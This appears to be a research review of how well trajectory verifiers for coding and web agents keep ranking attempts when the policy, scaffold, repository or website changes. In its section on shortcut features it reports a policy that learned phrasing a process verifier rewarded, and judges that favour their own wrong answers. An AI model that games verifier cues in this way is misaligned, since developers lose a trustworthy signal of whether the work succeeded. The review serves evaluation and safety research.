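# Do trajectory verifiers still rank well on new models, scaffolds, repositories and websites?

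## What a trajectory verifier learns, and what can change after training

A trajectory verifier is a trained language model that reads the record of an AI agent's attempt at a task and scores how likely the attempt is to have succeeded. Developers mainly use it to choose among an agent's several attempts at the same task, keeping the one with the highest score. They can also use its scores as the reward when training the agent. The verifier learns from the attempts of particular agents on particular codebases or websites, but developers often apply it to other agents working on other codebases or websites. Its training does not guarantee that it will still score good attempts above bad ones in these new settings.

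### A coding agent and a web agent

A coding agent receives a bug description and a copy of the repository, the files that make up a software project. It opens and edits files, runs commands and finally submits a patch, a line-by-line list of changes. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes two attempts to fix a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, that made a formatting function lose precision on decimal numbers. The correct fix takes one line. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times and submitted a working patch after 37 actions. An agent running GPT-4 found the right file but failed after 36 actions, having edited the file repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never run the project's tests.

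An agent's *policy* is the language model that chooses its actions, so these two attempts had different policies. Both used the same *scaffold*, SWE-agent. A scaffold is the software around the policy that supplies its prompts, tools, output format and limits. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt: the task, the agent's actions and any reasoning it wrote down, the environment's responses, and the final result.

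A web agent works in a browser, where its task might be to find a Sony camera in an online shop. In *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025), the agent sees each page as a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's elements. It replies with a command such as fill(423, "Sony Camera"), which types the words into element 423, and the browser returns the next state of the page. The trajectory is the alternating list of pages and commands.

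### From labelled attempts to a score

Later coding verifiers build on the method in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 real programming tasks from 11 Python repositories, each with a working environment and a set of tests. Pan and colleagues let agents attempt these tasks in the OpenHands scaffold, then ran the tests on every result to label each trajectory a success or failure without a human reader.

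They kept 1,318 successes for the verifier's training set: 875 from their fine-tuned Qwen model, the policy whose attempts the verifier would later rank (on-policy data), and 443 from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (off-policy data). They added an equal number of randomly chosen failures from each pool, for 2,636 trajectories in all.

Then they fine-tuned a language model, again a Qwen, to classify them. The prompt holds the whole trajectory and asks whether the assistant resolved the user's request. The right answer is YES if the tests passed and NO if they failed. At the time of use the written answer matters less than the model's confidence in it. The software reads off l_yes and l_no, the log probabilities of YES and NO as the next output, and computes

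score = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

A verifier of this kind is *execution-free*: it reads the trajectory without running any code. An *execution-based* verifier runs tests, often written by a model for the purpose, and ranks attempts by how many they pass. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) kept the execution-free approach and increased the training data to about 100,000 trajectories, drawn from roughly 170 repositories. *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) has the verifier write an analysis before it answers YES or NO.

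The model learns whatever in the text correlates with passing the tests, because the recipe never shows it what makes code correct. In the Django case, a reproduced bug and a clean edit suggest success, and many syntax errors suggest failure, but such signs are often missing. Mehtiyev and Assunção list 12 small bugs that none of 19 agents fixed. The best agents found the right file every time, and their patches ran and passed the agents' own checks, but in most cases they fixed a symptom and not the cause. Without the benchmark's tests, such a trajectory looks a lot like a success. The labels are also flawed, because tests from real repositories are often overly specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue, as Shum and colleagues point out.

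Some of the available cues have nothing to do with the code. By Pan and colleagues' counts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 67 of the 491 successes they collected from the two outside models (14%), but only about 3% of the failures. In that part of the data, text that reads like Claude's is therefore a reason in itself to answer YES. It is unknown whether their verifier learned this cue, but if it did, the cue would not help it rank several attempts by the same model.

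### Whole trajectories or single steps

The verifiers described so far are *outcome* verifiers, which give one score to a finished attempt. A *process* verifier scores each action as the agent works. Kim and colleagues argue that web agents need step scores because actions on live websites have consequences. For example, if an agent books a flight eight times so that a verifier can pick the best attempt, it buys eight tickets. Their verifier, Web-Shepherd, first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task. For each candidate action, it then estimates how complete each item is, counting "Yes" as complete and "In Progress" as half complete.

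The argument is weaker for code, where every attempt can run in its own copy of the repository and the developer can discard the rejected ones. Step scores also need step labels. Tests check only the end result, so Kim and colleagues had to collect about 40,000 comparisons between a good action and a worse one, starting from demonstrations by trained human annotators.

### Measuring a ranking

Most coding results use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python repositories. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable subset of SWE-bench. Human annotators reviewed each issue for clarity, correct tests and solvability, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

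Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each of 100 tasks. All eight succeed on 40 tasks, all eight fail on 30, and four of the eight succeed on the remaining 30.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@K | Share of tasks for which at least one of K trajectories succeeds; the ceiling for any selector | Pass@8 is 40 + 30 = 70% |
| Best@K (some papers write RM@K) | Share of tasks solved when the verifier picks one of the K trajectories | If it picks a success on 24 of the 30 divided tasks, Best@8 is 64% |
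| Selection gain | Best@K minus the success rate of a random pick from the same trajectories | A random pick solves 40 + 15 = 55%, so the gain is 9 points |
| Mixed-outcome tasks | Tasks on which some trajectories succeed and some fail | 30 tasks; on these alone the gain is 80 − 50 = 30 points |
| AUC | Probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is chance | Successes at 0.9 and 0.4, failures at 0.6 and 0.2: three of four pairs in the right order, 0.75 |
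| Calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between the stated probability of success and the observed success rate | If trajectories scored 0.9 succeed 60% of the time, the gap there is 0.3 |

Pan and colleagues' agent made sixteen attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. At least one attempt succeeded on 42.8% of tasks (Pass@16), and the attempt their verifier chose succeeded on 32.0% (Best@16). On about 11% of tasks, then, the verifier chose a failing patch when a working one was available. A single attempt solved 20.6% of tasks, 11.4 points less than the verifier's choices. That difference only approximates the gain from selection, because the single attempt ran without random sampling and the other fifteen ran with it.

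The size of a reported gain depends heavily on which tasks a paper counts. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Best@8 of 73.8% against 57.9% for a random pick, a gain of 15.9 points. This covers only the 148 mixed-outcome tasks in the data, the only ones where choosing can help. Over all 500 tasks of the benchmark, the gain is about 4.7 points. Both figures are correct, but a gain on mixed-outcome tasks should not be compared with another paper's gain on all tasks.

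AUC usually pools trajectories from all tasks, so a verifier that could only tell easy tasks from hard ones would score above 0.5 but have no selection gain. To measure calibration error, Shum and colleagues sort the trajectories into ten bins by score and compute the absolute difference between the mean score and the success rate in each bin. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of trajectories. Halving every score would change this error but not the ranking.

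### What changes in the text

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the trajectories a verifier was trained on and those it has to judge. A new policy, scaffold, repository or website can cause it, and each changes the text of the trajectories differently.

A new policy brings different work habits and a different writing style. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 coding trajectories. In the same scaffold, GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per task, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.8 and Claude Opus 5 47.6. The GPT models made more than half of their edits through short Python scripts, while the Claude Opus models made fewer than 8% that way. Such habits are a poor guide to success. They found 60 pairs of agents with the same scaffold and nearly equal solve rates, and the agents in every pair differed clearly on at least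 two of six workflow measures.

A policy can also change while its name stays the same. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to extra high increased its number of actions from 24.2 to 43.4. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning lengthened one agent's attempts from 69.9 to 106.7 tool-calling turns per task.

Length shows how a cue can turn around. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that for every one of their 19 agents, failed attempts were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. Part of the reason is that hard tasks take longer. When they compared different agents on the same task, the successful attempts were on average about 10% longer. A verifier that had learned from one agent to distrust long trajectories would then tend to favour the wrong agent when it had to choose between two. (They had one run per agent and task, so their data leave open how length relates to success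 among repeated attempts by a single agent.)

Longer trajectories may not fit into the verifier. Pan and colleagues trained theirs on trajectories of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments). Shum and colleagues used newer trajectories to test the effect of length. Only 12.5% of these fit within 32,000 tokens, and a verifier with that limit gave the rest no score. Wang and colleagues instead keep only the last 64,000 tokens of a longer trajectory.

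A new scaffold changes the format of the record. Mehtiyev and Assunção counted about 350 characters in SWE-agent's instructions to the policy and 5,602 in those of OpenHands. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes SWE-agent as offering special commands for searching, viewing and editing, and mini-SWE-agent as offering only a general command line. The same edit can therefore appear as a structured tool call in one record and as a line of shell code in another. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with a dedicated editing tool in a scaffold resembling SWE-agent and 92.4% in Claude Code. Some scaffolds leave no turn-by-turn record. One of these is MoatlessTools, which leads the policy through fixed stages. Pan and colleagues had to design a separate input and train separate verifiers for it.

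Changing the scaffold affects task outcomes less than it affects trajectory format. With recent Claude models, Mehtiyev and Assunção found that two scaffolds led to the same result on 85% to 93% of tasks, whereas two models in the same scaffold did so on 47% to 88%. A verifier that responded only to the quality of the work should therefore still rank fairly well on a new scaffold. If a verifier's ranking collapsed there, that would suggest it depends on surface form.

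A new repository brings different file layouts, naming conventions, test tools and error messages, and often a different kind of bug. Training data can be unevenly spread across repositories. Of Pan and colleagues' 491 successes from outside models, 155 came from moto and only three from bokeh. The reference fixes in SWE-Gym edit 69.8 lines on average, compared with 32.8 in SWE-bench. An agent's behaviour remains recognisable across repositories, though. Badertdinov and Golubev used eight behavioural features to identify the correct combination of model and scaffold among 111. They succeeded in 85.1% of trials on repositories they had not used for the profile, where chance is 0.9%. They caution that differences in the mix of tasks may have helped.

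On a new website, the page outline differs in the order of the elements, their labels and numbers, and the steps that lead to a purchase. Element 423 may be a search box in one shop and a link to the returns policy in another. Kim and colleagues wrote their checklists in general terms, using "filtering" for whatever particular filters a site offers, partly to avoid biasing the verifier towards specific websites.

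These changes seldom happen one at a time. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) notes that earlier trajectory studies used different models for different agents, so the scaffold's effect can't be separated from the model's. Other tests change one of these factors or none. Pan and colleagues' 32.0% comes from repositories absent from the training data, but with the same scaffold and main policy as in training. Hu and Chong used 258,000 trajectories from 1,655 repositories, all generated by Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands, so their verifier's 78% accuracy is for a familiar policy and scaffold. They also held out issues at random for the test, rather than whole repositories.

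## Theory: why a verifier can rank well on old trajectories and badly on new ones

Some changes to trajectories leave a verifier's ranking intact and others reverse it, depending on how they affect the link between what a trajectory shows and whether it succeeded. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for training agents with learned scores, noted that machine-learning models usually make meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on, yet a reward model (a model that scores an agent's behaviour) should stay accurate on states the agent has never visited.

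Statisticians divide distribution shift into three kinds:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Ranking of attempts at one task | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | How common success is | What successes look like and what failures look like | Unharmed | Harmed |
| Covariate shift | What trajectories look like | The chance of success, given what a trajectory shows | Harmed where the verifier learned too little | Harmed where the verifier learned too little |
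| Concept shift | The chance of success, given the same visible behaviour | The behaviour itself | Harmed if good signs become neutral or bad ones | Harmed |

In practice, these changes usually occur together. A stronger policy succeeds more often, writes differently, and may run tests for different reasons than a weaker one.

### Label shift: success becomes more or less common

Suppose that a certain score is three times likelier for a successful attempt than for a failed one. Bayes' rule then gives

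odds of success after seeing the score = odds before × 3

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of attempts succeed, the odds go from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.75, which is a 43% chance of success (0.75/1.75). If 70% of attempts succeed, they go from 2.33 to 7, an 87.5% chance. A frozen verifier reports the same number in both cases, so it must be badly calibrated in at least one of them.

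The change in success rate multiplies every candidate's odds by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. An attempt with a ratio of three still ranks above one with a ratio of two. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that AUC does not depend on the balance of successes and failures, so it stays the same too.

Developers often create a label shift when they balance the training data. Pan and colleagues trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, but their agent solved only 20.6% of its tasks in a single attempt. In balanced data, a score of 0.75 corresponds to a ratio of three. At a 20.6% success rate, the same ratio means a 44% chance of success. A developer who knows the new success rate can correct the scores with the formula above, without retraining. The correction matters for rules that use the level of a score, such as stopping at the first attempt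 that scores above 0.5, but it doesn't change which of eight attempts scores highest.

Label shift changes how much a good ranking can help. Suppose a model makes two independent attempts at a task, each with success rate p, and a verifier ranks a success above a failure 80% of the time. The verifier's choice matters only if one attempt succeeds and the other fails, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Compared with choosing at random, the verifier therefore raises the success rate by 2p(1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.5), which is 15 percentage points at p = 0.5 but only 5.4 at p = 0.9. So a smaller gain on a stronger model is not enough to show that the verifier ranks that model's attempts less accurately.

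### Covariate shift: the trajectories look different

The change of format between scaffolds is close to pure covariate shift, because the same edit is equally good or bad in either format. A verifier trained on few edits in the new format might score them incorrectly, but more varied training data can in principle fix this, because each trajectory still has one correct answer.

Translation gives a fairly clean test of the idea. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a reward model that compared English summaries and translated its inputs into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy at picking the summary that people preferred was 72.3% in English, where guessing gives 50%. Translating only the source text lowered it to 70.3%, and translating only the summaries lowered it to 65.7%. Calibration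 error rose from 14.5% to 20.0% with translated summaries, but fell to 10.8% with translated source texts. (Machine translation may also have blurred real differences in quality between the summaries, so some of the drop may not be the reward model's fault.)

If the source text corresponds to an agent's task and the summary to its work, a new policy should hurt a verifier's ranking more than a new repository. But the analogy is loose, because a trajectory also contains the environment's outputs, so a new repository changes much of the trajectory as well as the task description.

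LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the summaries. Light damage reduced accuracy faster than it reduced the model's confidence. Heavy damage reduced confidence too, and calibration became better than on the original text. Overconfidence was therefore worst on somewhat unfamiliar text, which is probably the more common case when a developer moves a verifier from one coding agent to another.

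A new policy does not always make a judge poorly calibrated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers by four language models, froze it, and applied it to a fifth model while that model was changing in training. The judge's calibration error over 25,600 answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a second judge that used the same underlying model but read out its confidence differently. The method of turning a model's output into a probability therefore mattered a good deal, at least for short answers with an answer key.

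### Concept shift and shortcut features

A shortcut feature is something in the text that predicts success in the training data without making the work correct. Running the tests can be one. Suppose policy A runs the tests only once it has a plausible fix. Test runs then predict success in its trajectories, and a verifier will learn to reward them. Policy B runs the tests after every edit, so the reward raises all its scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. Policy C runs the tests repeatedly because they keep failing, so its worse attempts contain more test runs and the verifier would rank them higher, even if it had learned A's data perfectly. Training on more data from A would reinforce this error.

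The link between length and success can change in the same way, as the comparison between agents in the previous section suggested. The link between tone and success may change too. A confident closing summary may go with success for a policy that reports its doubts, but it doesn't help predict success for a policy that ends every attempt that way.

Wang and colleagues measured how the link between such behaviours and success varies between settings. They had a language model mark 24 features in coding trajectories and in the user's follow-up messages, then compared success rates with and without each feature. On SWE-bench, attempts that repeated the same failed action at least three times succeeded 20 points less often than the others. In sessions with real users, such attempts succeeded 6 points more often. Insufficient testing went with a 21-point drop on SWE-bench and a 1-point drop in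 real use, which is indistinguishable from zero. Part of the contrast arises because success in real use meant merged or surviving code, not passing tests. The looping figure for SWE-bench also rests on only 47 trajectories. Still, a verifier that had learned to penalise loops on SWE-bench would also penalise them in real use, where the penalty no longer helps. Wang and colleagues suspect that similar cues, specific to one policy, explain why one of their verifiers helped with one Claude model and did harm with another.

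A sign that helps predict failure can also be missing from a trajectory. *Strained Coherence* (2026) examines cases where an agent writes down a problem with its plan and then goes ahead anyway. Among 44 trajectories by a Qwen model, those with this sign failed 47 percentage points more often than the rest. Among 43 by a Gemma model, the difference was not statistically significant, partly because 13 of them contained no written reasoning in which the sign could appear. In the third of Gemma trajectories with the most reasoning, the gap was 30 percentage points. The sign may mean much the same for both models, but a verifier that relies on it can't use it when the trajectory omits the agent's reasoning.

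Rephrasing responses can show how much a verifier's scores depend on wording. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites an experiment in which researchers trained a policy against a process verifier and then rephrased its responses. This removed 43% of the gain in reward, so a large part of what the policy had learned was to use phrasing that the verifier scored highly.

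### What a pooled AUC can hide

Because AUC usually pools all tasks, it can hide even selection that is worse than random. Take one easy and one hard task, with four attempts at each. On the easy task, three successes score 0.8 and one failure scores 0.9. On the hard task, one success scores 0.1 and three failures score 0.2. AUC compares every success with every failure:

| Pairs | Number | In the right order |
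|---|---|---|
| Easy successes (0.8) and easy failure (0.9) | 3 | 0 |
| Easy successes (0.8) and hard failures (0.2) | 9 | 9 |
| Hard success (0.1) and hard failures (0.2) | 3 | 0 |
| Hard success (0.1) and easy failure (0.9) | 1 | 0 |

The AUC is 9/16, or about 0.56, which is better than chance, because the verifier has learned which task is easier. But it ranks the attempts at each task backwards, so the highest-scoring attempt at each one fails. A random pick would succeed 75% of the time on the easy task and 25% on the hard one, or 50% on average.

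Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within tasks + (1 − λ) × AUC between tasks

Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same task. In the example, λ is 6/16, the AUC within tasks is 0 and the AUC between tasks is 9/10, so the overall AUC is again 9/16.

With many tasks, λ becomes tiny. If all N tasks have the same number of attempts and p is the success rate on a task, then

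λ = (average of p(1 − p) over the tasks) / (N × P(1 − P))

where P is the overall success rate. The average in the numerator can never exceed P(1 − P), so λ is at most 1/N. Shum and colleagues computed AUC over 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks. At most 0.2% of the pairs behind such a figure compare two attempts at the same task. Their verifier does improve selection, but its AUC could have been nearly as high if it did not.

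Bulut found this in real data, though with probes of a model's internal state rather than verifiers of finished work. One probe used the state after the first four tokens of a mathematical solution to predict whether the solution would be right. Its AUC was 0.849 when solutions were pooled across problems, but 0.496, about chance, among solutions to the same problem. On a larger set of 192,000 solutions, an estimate of each problem's difficulty reached an AUC of 0.873 without using the solution's text.

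Pooled AUC can also make a verifier look worse than it is. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out that a model can rank well inside each group and still have a poor overall AUC if its scores aren't comparable across groups. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* put each group's scores on a different scale and found that pooled AUC was on average 0.072 lower than within-group AUC. A verifier that scores every attempt in an unfamiliar repository too low would have a lower pooled AUC for the same reason, though its choices among those attempts would not change. Later sections therefore give more weight to Best@K than to AUC, and the two diverge in several experiments.

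### How picking the maximum magnifies rare errors

Best@K depends only on the attempt with the highest score. Suppose a verifier ranks attempts perfectly, except that each failed attempt has a 2% chance of scoring higher than every success. With 4 failures, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time fails 24 times in 32 attempts on average, and with 24 failures the chance rises to 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%.

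The AUC within the task would look excellent in both cases, at 0.98. If a new policy raised the rate of falsely high scores from 0.2% to 2%, AUC would fall only from 0.998 to 0.98, but the chance of a false winner among 24 failures would rise from 5% to 38%.

More attempts also bring more chances of a real success, so Best@K first rises and then falls. For this agent, an attempt avoids being a false winner with probability 1 − 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.985. It is an ordinary failure with probability 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.735. The verifier picks a success whenever there are no false winners and the attempts are not all ordinary failures, so

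Best@K = 0.985ᴷ − 0.735ᴷ

This rises from 25% for one attempt to 81% for ten, then falls to 62% for 32, while Pass@K climbs to nearly 100%. Shum and colleagues saw a similar pattern in which verifiers trained on fewer than about 5,000 trajectories could get worse as the number of candidates grew. They attribute this to larger pools being more likely to contain an unfamiliar trajectory, since one falsely high score can be enough to make the verifier choose wrongly.

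The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Attempts by one policy at one task often share a mistake, and a verifier fooled by one attempt may be fooled by all of them. In the extreme case, the verifier is fooled by every failed attempt on 2% of tasks and by none on the rest, so the chance of a false winner stays at 2% however many failures there are. For real verifiers, the chance is presumably between 2% and 38%, so a developer can't calculate it from the average error rate alone.

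### Do stronger models make errors that are harder to detect?

The label-shift calculation assumed that new failures look like the old ones. This may not hold for a stronger policy, which avoids the obvious blunders, so its remaining failures may look much more like successes.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested the hypothesis by having 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in natural language, then having each model judge the answers of all 15. To keep the comparison fair, they measured error detection only on questions that every model had answered wrongly at least once. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. In all three subjects, nearly all the judges rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from strong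 models than from weak ones, including two judges that reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

To look for the cause, they also had a separate model check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, elementary mistakes and missing final answers. It found fewer of these in stronger models' answers. In the answers they read closely, strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

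By Bayes' rule, even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, its acceptance would multiply the odds of correctness by only 1/0.32 = 3.1 for the weak model and 1/0.83 = 1.2 for the strong one. Its acceptance is therefore little evidence that the strong model's solution is correct. But the judges also accepted correct answers more often when a strong model had written them, so part of the effect may be a general rise in scores. Such a rise would make the yes-or-no verdicts less reliable but could leave a ranking by score intact.

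*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern for single steps in difficult mathematical proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two.

The main evidence on the other side comes from code selection. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained verifiers to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five, all written by the same model. The training programs came from models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. On programs by larger models from the same families, accuracy fell by only about 5 percentage points on average. The best verifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 83.7%, compared with 32% for guessing.

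In that test, each wrong program passed at most half of its test cases. When the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the cases, the same verifier's accuracy fell to 66.8%, even though weak models had written them. This suggests that strong models' errors may be hard to detect mainly because they are closer to being right. If so, that would reconcile the two studies, because a test that holds closeness fixed removes most of the effect. The verifier's training may also contribute to the difference, since Zhou and colleagues used general models with a prompt. The strong models in Venkatkrishna and colleagues' test were also only 5 to 13 points better than the weak ones on a separate coding benchmark, a smaller gap than in many real upgrades.

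Whether a verifier catches an error can depend on which model made it, as well as on strength. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. This is a reason for caution with coding verifiers, which often start from the same family of models as the policy they judge. It is unclear how much of the effect remains after a verifier is trained on labelled failures.

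According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models find omissions harder to detect than contradictions or invented facts, because an omission leaves no incorrect text to notice. A patch that fails to handle one kind of input is an example.

### From single answers to long trajectories

Much of this evidence concerns single answers. A trajectory gives a verifier more information, such as error messages and test results. But the agent also sees this information and can fix the problems it reveals, so the remaining failures are mainly ones that nothing in the trajectory exposes. A stronger agent should be better at fixing visible problems, so the hypothesis could hold even more strongly for trajectories.

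Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied coding, terminal and data-analysis trajectories in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. In 84.1% of the failed coding and terminal runs, the final step looked correct on its own. When they asked six leading models to find the first mistake, the best result was 26.8% on coding runs and 32.3% on terminal runs. The models' guesses were furthest off on the longest trajectories.

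A verifier only has to tell whether a run failed, not where. Rahman and colleagues conclude that this is much easier and does not get harder with length, citing best F1 scores of 69.9% on coding runs and 88.2% on terminal runs of similar length. (F1 combines the share of failed runs that a judge flags with the share of flagged runs that did fail.) But F1, unlike AUC, depends on how common failure is, and 51% of the coding runs failed, compared with 75% of the terminal runs. A judge that flagged every run would score 67.5% and 85.7%, only slightly below the leading models. GPT-5.5, which had the best score on coding runs, flagged 82% of the failed runs but also about 55% of the correct ones. The difference in scores between the two sets mostly reflects their failure rates, so it is weak evidence about the effect of length.

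Training on trajectories helps, but failures remain harder to recognise than successes. Before training, Hu and Chong's model accepted nearly everything. After training, it recognised 85% of the successful runs and 64% of the failed ones on the familiar policy and scaffold. Hu and Chong suggest that the signs of failure may be too varied and subtle. At these rates, acceptance multiplies the odds of success by about 2.4 (0.85/0.36), compared with 1.2 for a strong model's mathematics and 3.1 for a weak one's.

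Neither study compares the failures of a weak and a strong agent on the same tasks, as Zhou and colleagues did for single answers. The hypothesis is therefore plausible for long trajectories and has a clear mechanism, but the evidence for it is indirect.

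## Frozen verifiers reused on other models and scaffolds

The simplest way to test whether a verifier works on new agents is to freeze it, have it choose among attempts by an agent it wasn't trained on, and count the tasks its choices solve. Developers do much the same when they use a released verifier with a new agent. This test shows whether an old verifier still helps, but it is much worse at showing why one has stopped helping, because released verifiers differ in size, amount of training data, context length and the agents they were trained on.

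### An old verifier on three policies

Shum and colleagues ran the most informative test of this kind. They used three policies: OpenHands-LM-32B and two stronger models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max. Each policy attempted each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks 32 times in the same scaffold, OpenHands.

Three execution-free verifiers then chose among the attempts: Pan and colleagues' SWE-Gym verifier, one that came with the open coding agent DeepSWE, and Shum and colleagues' own SWE-RM, whose training data included attempts by both Qwen3-Coder models. For comparison, two execution-based selectors ran tests on the patches: Agentless, which generates tests that reproduce the bug, and a test-based component of DeepSWE.

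| Tasks solved (%) | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no selection | 37.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| SWE-Gym verifier, Best@32 | 41.6 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE verifier, Best@32 | 44.6 | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM, Best@32 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 74.6 |
| Agentless tests, Best@32 | 42.4 | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| DeepSWE tests, Best@32 | 44.2 | 54.6 | 67.6 |

Shum and colleagues give no single-attempt figure for OpenHands-LM-32B. The 37.2% comes from OpenHands, the scaffold's developer, which also released that model.

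Selecting attempts with the SWE-Gym verifier raised OpenHands-LM-32B's score by about 4.4 points but lowered Flash's by 0.4 and Max's by 1.6. Those losses amount to two and eight tasks out of 500, too few to show that the verifier does harm. But on Flash and Max, using it to choose among 32 attempts was no better than making one attempt. Better selection was possible, since using SWE-RM on the same attempts gave scores 10.8 points higher on Flash and 9.2 points higher on Max than using the SWE-Gym verifier.

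Pan and colleagues' verifier helped on OpenHands LM 32B but not on the newer models, which is the pattern distribution shift would produce. OpenRouter's *OpenHands LM 32B V0.1* (2025) describes that model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fine-tuned with techniques from SWE-Gym, so its attempts are probably the closest of the three models' to those the verifier learned from.

Agentless complicates this reading because its gains declined by almost the same amount, from 5.2 points on OpenHands-LM-32B to 1.0 on Flash and a loss of 2.0 on Max. It ranks patches by running tests on them, so an unfamiliar writing style or workflow can't explain its decline. The 37.2% may understate how often OpenHands-LM-32B succeeded in these runs, which would make every gain in the first column too large. Alternatively, the stronger models' failed patches may pass simple tests more often, which would fit the hypothesis that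 strong models make errors that are harder to detect. Either would also explain some of the SWE-Gym verifier's decline.

SWE-RM's row includes a small test of transfer in the opposite direction, to a policy older and weaker than those it was trained on. Its training attempts came from the two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, yet it gained 11.6 points on OpenHands-LM-32B, compared with 10.4 on Flash and 7.6 on Max. So a verifier can help a policy that is missing from its training data, but developers usually need it to keep working on a newer and stronger one.

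### AUC did not reveal the failure

The same experiment shows how little a pooled AUC can say about selection:

| Verifier | AUC (LM-32B / Flash / Max) | Calibration error (LM-32B / Flash / Max) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.718 / 0.776 / 0.752 | 0.164 / 0.223 / 0.283 |
| DeepSWE | 0.732 / 0.758 / 0.740 | 0.118 / 0.124 / 0.139 |
| SWE-RM | 0.748 / 0.783 / 0.768 | 0.080 / 0.051 / 0.047 |

The SWE-Gym verifier had its lowest AUC on OpenHands-LM-32B, the only policy where it helped. On Flash, its AUC was only 0.007 below SWE-RM's, but the attempts it chose solved 10.8 percentage points fewer tasks, so a developer who checked only AUC before reusing it would have missed the problem. Nearly all the pairs in a pooled AUC compare attempts at different tasks, so the verifier could have still separated easy tasks from hard ones while losing most of its ability to choose between attempts at the same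 task.

The SWE-Gym verifier's calibration error rose with each stronger policy, but this is weak evidence that it ranked trajectories worse. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between a verifier's average score and the policy's success rate. If the verifier's scores had averaged 0.4 on every policy, that gap would have grown from 0.03 to 0.12 and then to 0.27 because the policies succeeded more often. This label shift could explain most of the increase in calibration error without any change in the ranking, though it could not explain the lost selection gain. Shum and colleagues don't report the average scores, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

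### Is the old verifier's window too short?

There is a duller explanation for the SWE-Gym verifier's failure: most of the new attempts may have been too long for its 32,000-token window. Shum and colleagues tried a verifier with different windows, leaving out of the selection any attempt that did not fit:

| Window (tokens) | Attempts that receive a score | Best@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
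| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

They do not name the policy, but 74.4% is close to SWE-RM's result on Qwen3-Coder-Max, a model that solves 67.0% of tasks in a single attempt. With a 16,000-token window, the verifier scored only about 80 of 16,000 attempts and unsurprisingly did no better than that single-attempt rate. With 32,000 tokens, it could score an average of four attempts per task but gained only 0.4 points.

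A short context window is nearly enough to explain the SWE-Gym verifier's result on Max. A better-trained verifier with the same window reached 67.4%, two points (ten tasks) above the SWE-Gym verifier's 65.4%. Some of that difference may be noise, because going from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens raised Best@32 by 1.4 points although it added scores for only 0.5% of the attempts.

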